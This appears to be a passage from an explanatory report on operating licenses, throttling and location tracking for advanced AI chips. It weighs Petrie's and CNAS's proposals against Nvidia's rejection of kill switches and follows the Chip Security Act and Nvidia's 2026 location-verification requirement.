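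Nvidia and Petrie both allow for networks with no outside connection. In the firmware design, the owner could collect the chips' IDs, email them to the regulator and copy the returned files onto the chips. The security blocks need more traffic. Petrie estimates the random numbers at about 10 kilobytes, apparently for each chip, so 100,000 chips with daily licenses would send out a gigabyte a day. By comparison, an air-gapped site can register Nvidia's DLS appliance with three short pieces of text and then needs a new file only every three years.

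The kind of data also matters, because a security officer can read three lines of text before the text leaves the building but can't easily tell a gigabyte of random numbers from a gigabyte of encrypted secrets. Petrie acknowledges that operators of air-gapped data centers may object to this.

### Customers and adversaries

Nvidia lets a GPU run normally without a license for 20 minutes after boot, which makes sense for a paying customer whose license server is slow to respond. The allowance in a security block starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so an owner can't use the chip at all without a license. This is safer for the regulator, but if an honest operator restarted 100,000 chips after a power failure, every chip would have to wait for its license.

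Some people run Nvidia's licensed software without a license. Nvidia loses revenue as a result, but it can use audits and the courts to recover the money from businesses. A government that wants to keep smuggled chips from working can't rely on audits, because the owners are hiding the chips.

Manufacturers don't usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, so CNAS recommends introducing operating licenses in stages. In minimally adversarial settings, early firmware versions would be an extra precaution on exports that governments had already planned to allow. Chips that reveal tampering would come next, for covertly adversarial settings where inspectors can visit. Chips that resist tampering, and so don't depend on inspections, would come last, for openly adversarial settings. CNAS estimates that leading companies would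 need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

Petrie's 2025 design is meant for the hardest of these settings. Its main goal is to prevent a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking at least 10,000 chips, and its more ambitious goal is to prevent a state from doing the same openly. It is still uncertain whether anyone can build such protection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) supports licenses of this kind but lists protection against tampering, possibly by states, among the unsolved problems.

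*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents firmware features as a way to reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips, not as a replacement for export controls. Petrie similarly argues that physical attacks on his firmware design might succeed on individual chips but could be expensive and unreliable on thousands. A license that disabled most smuggled chips would be useful for export control, but it might not be enough for an agreement between rival states about large-scale AI training, since each side would worry about the chips that still worked.

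### Slowing a training job

Petrie's proposed chips would halt when their licenses run out. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a chip in an unauthorized place could deactivate or limit its functions. Nvidia slows unlicensed GPUs, in stages for graphics products and straight to an idle level for compute vGPUs.

Large training jobs usually run in steps, and at each step every GPU has to wait for the slowest. Suppose computing a step takes *c* seconds and exchanging the results takes *m*. If one GPU slows to a fraction *f* of its normal speed and the exchange takes as long as before, each step takes

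c ÷ f + m.

If a normal step takes 0.8 seconds of computing and 0.2 seconds of exchange, slowing one GPU to 10% of its speed lengthens every step from 1 second to 8.2 seconds, so the job runs at 12% of its normal rate. In a job with 1,000 GPUs, one missing license would waste about as much capacity as switching off 878 of them.

Stopping the GPU would probably do less harm than slowing it. The job would fail with an error, and the operator could restart it from its last saved state without that GPU. If the job saves its progress every hour and takes 15 minutes to restart, the operator loses at most an hour and a quarter. A slowed GPU produces no error. If nobody noticed it for eight hours, the job would lose about seven hours of progress, plus the 15 minutes to restart without it. Under these assumptions, slowing the GPU wastes more time than stopping it whenever the staff take longer than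 about 70 minutes to find the slow GPU.

The comparison changes if every chip in a cluster loses its license, as would happen if a regulator refused to renew the licenses. Stopping the chips is clearly more effective against a smuggler than slowing them. Ten thousand chips at 10% speed can do the work of 1,000, so a 30-day training run would take about 300 days, and the owner could shorten it by adding more slowed chips. A regulator would have to cut the speed to less than 5% to stretch a 90-day run to five years. Slowed chips could still run a finished model for a few users, which takes far less computation than training one.

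Slowing a chip is better than shutting it down when the license is missing by mistake. Nvidia's customers have lost licenses because of a wrong clock, an undocumented server and an upgrade in the wrong order, and a regulator's system would also have faults. A slow chip lets its owner save work, find the cause and keep essential services running. If a regulator wrongly refused a license, the owner could appeal without shutting down completely.

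A system that halts chips could provide some of this protection with a warning. In Petrie's firmware design, the last 1% of a 10^15-cycle license lasts about an hour and 40 minutes at full speed, which should be enough to save a training job. A regulator could also require chips to give a warning, then run slowly for a period, then halt. The slow period would need to be long enough for an appeal, with the chips running too slowly to be worth using for training. To set that speed, the regulator would have to know *f*, which Nvidia doesn't publish for its own throttling.

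### Nvidia's objection and China's questions

Nvidia publicly rejected built-in controls in August 2025, the week after Chinese regulators summoned the company over its H20, a data-center GPU made for the Chinese market. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a news report of the regulators' claim that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. The quoted passage contains no technical evidence. Meanwhile, American politicians were considering rules requiring location checks. Nvidia published its answer in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

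Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's GPUs contain any of the three and argues that they never should. A kill switch here means a control that lets someone other than the owner disable a chip. Nvidia mainly argues that any such control is a single point of failure, because hackers or a hostile government that gained access to it could disable hospital scanners, air-traffic systems and supercomputers. It also argues that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology.

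Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that government access alone was enough to undermine users' confidence. The company distinguishes such hardware from optional software that the user controls, like the feature that locates a lost phone. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

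### What supporters reply

CNAS had already argued that chips can be governed without secret monitoring or insecure backdoors. The owner would know about the license and could see what information left the site. CNAS wants the mechanisms mainly on the data-center chips that export controls already cover, so most of the devices on Nvidia's list would be unaffected.

In Petrie's designs, a chip stops when no new license arrives, so a hacker has no "off" signal to send, and the mechanism works even on a chip that its owner has hidden and disconnected. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could use it to issue licenses and keep chips running, but not to switch them off.

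There are other ways to cause a shutdown. If somebody destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop permanently once their licenses ran out. An attack on the system that delivers licenses could stop the chips within days. Petrie suggests keeping backups of the key in several places, delivering licenses by satellite or physical transport in an emergency, and requiring several independent parties to sign each license. These measures reduce the danger of a single point of failure, although requiring more signers would also let more parties block a license.

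Nvidia's complaint about control still applies, because an owner whose chips stop when a regulator refuses a license has lost the use of them, whether or not anyone sent a signal. Supporters intend the license to work this way. Better engineering won't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about who should have the final say over a powerful chip.

### Where the driver license fits in the dispute

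Nvidia's license system is consistent with its denial, because the check applies to software that Nvidia openly documents and customers accept it by contract. The system also doesn't support China's claim about the H20, because a customer can use a GPU for computing on bare metal or with pass-through without any license server.

vGPU licensing fits awkwardly into Nvidia's distinction between optional software and hardware kill switches. Customers choose whether to use vGPUs, but the contract forbids those who do to disable the license check. With CLS, Nvidia could also refuse a renewal, and a compute vGPU would then presumably fall to an idle level once its lease expired. That is close to a remote kill switch, except that the customer agreed to it and can avoid it by running a DLS appliance or not using vGPUs.

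The IP addresses in the CLS lease records also often indicate roughly where a machine is, but Nvidia receives such records from DLS customers only if they send them.

The 2021 mining limits are a closer precedent for a restriction by the manufacturer. Petrie thinks his firmware mechanism would probably be simpler than those limits, because it wouldn't have to recognize what kind of work the GPU was doing. Nvidia chose to limit mining for its own commercial reasons, whereas its 2025 statement is about controls that governments would impose. The precedent is therefore better evidence of what Nvidia can build than of what it should accept.

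### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, deals with location and doesn't require an operating license. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025. It would require the Commerce Department to make rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by location or through inventory checks. The draft allows for inspections, company statements or "ping-based" checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

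In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. If the round trip through optical fiber takes one millisecond, the chip is at most about 60 miles away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network delays could also cause it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the check would be accurate to about 50 miles and would need only a software update. That accuracy should be enough to identify the country in most cases, but not near a border.

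The group also argues that the bill "prohibits" the vulnerabilities Nvidia warned about. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." The government therefore couldn't use the bill to demand a kill switch, but the quoted words don't forbid one.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the bill's sponsors, eventually wants to go further. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he says he wants hardware to establish whether a chip has been smuggled, and then a licensing mechanism that stops smuggled chips from operating. He says the bill requires proof of location but only a study of additional measures. Nvidia's objection to kill switches therefore applies to the licensing mechanism Foster wants, but not to the bill's requirements.

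Whether tracking is practical is also disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, but they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

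Nvidia soon made the industry group's position harder to defend by announcing, on 30 November 2026, that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software dates from 2025 and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs for government audits. It assesses location using data from the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

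Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The requirement also doesn't cover foreign buyers who aren't neoclouds. Nvidia describes the software as a means of verification and doesn't mention any ability to disable a GPU that fails the check. A smuggler could presumably keep using a chip that no longer appeared in the records, whereas under an operating license the chip would stop working when its allowance ran out.

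*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to begin testifying in Congress about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. At a Senate hearing that week, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

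The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defense bill, along with measures to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and to restrict chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.
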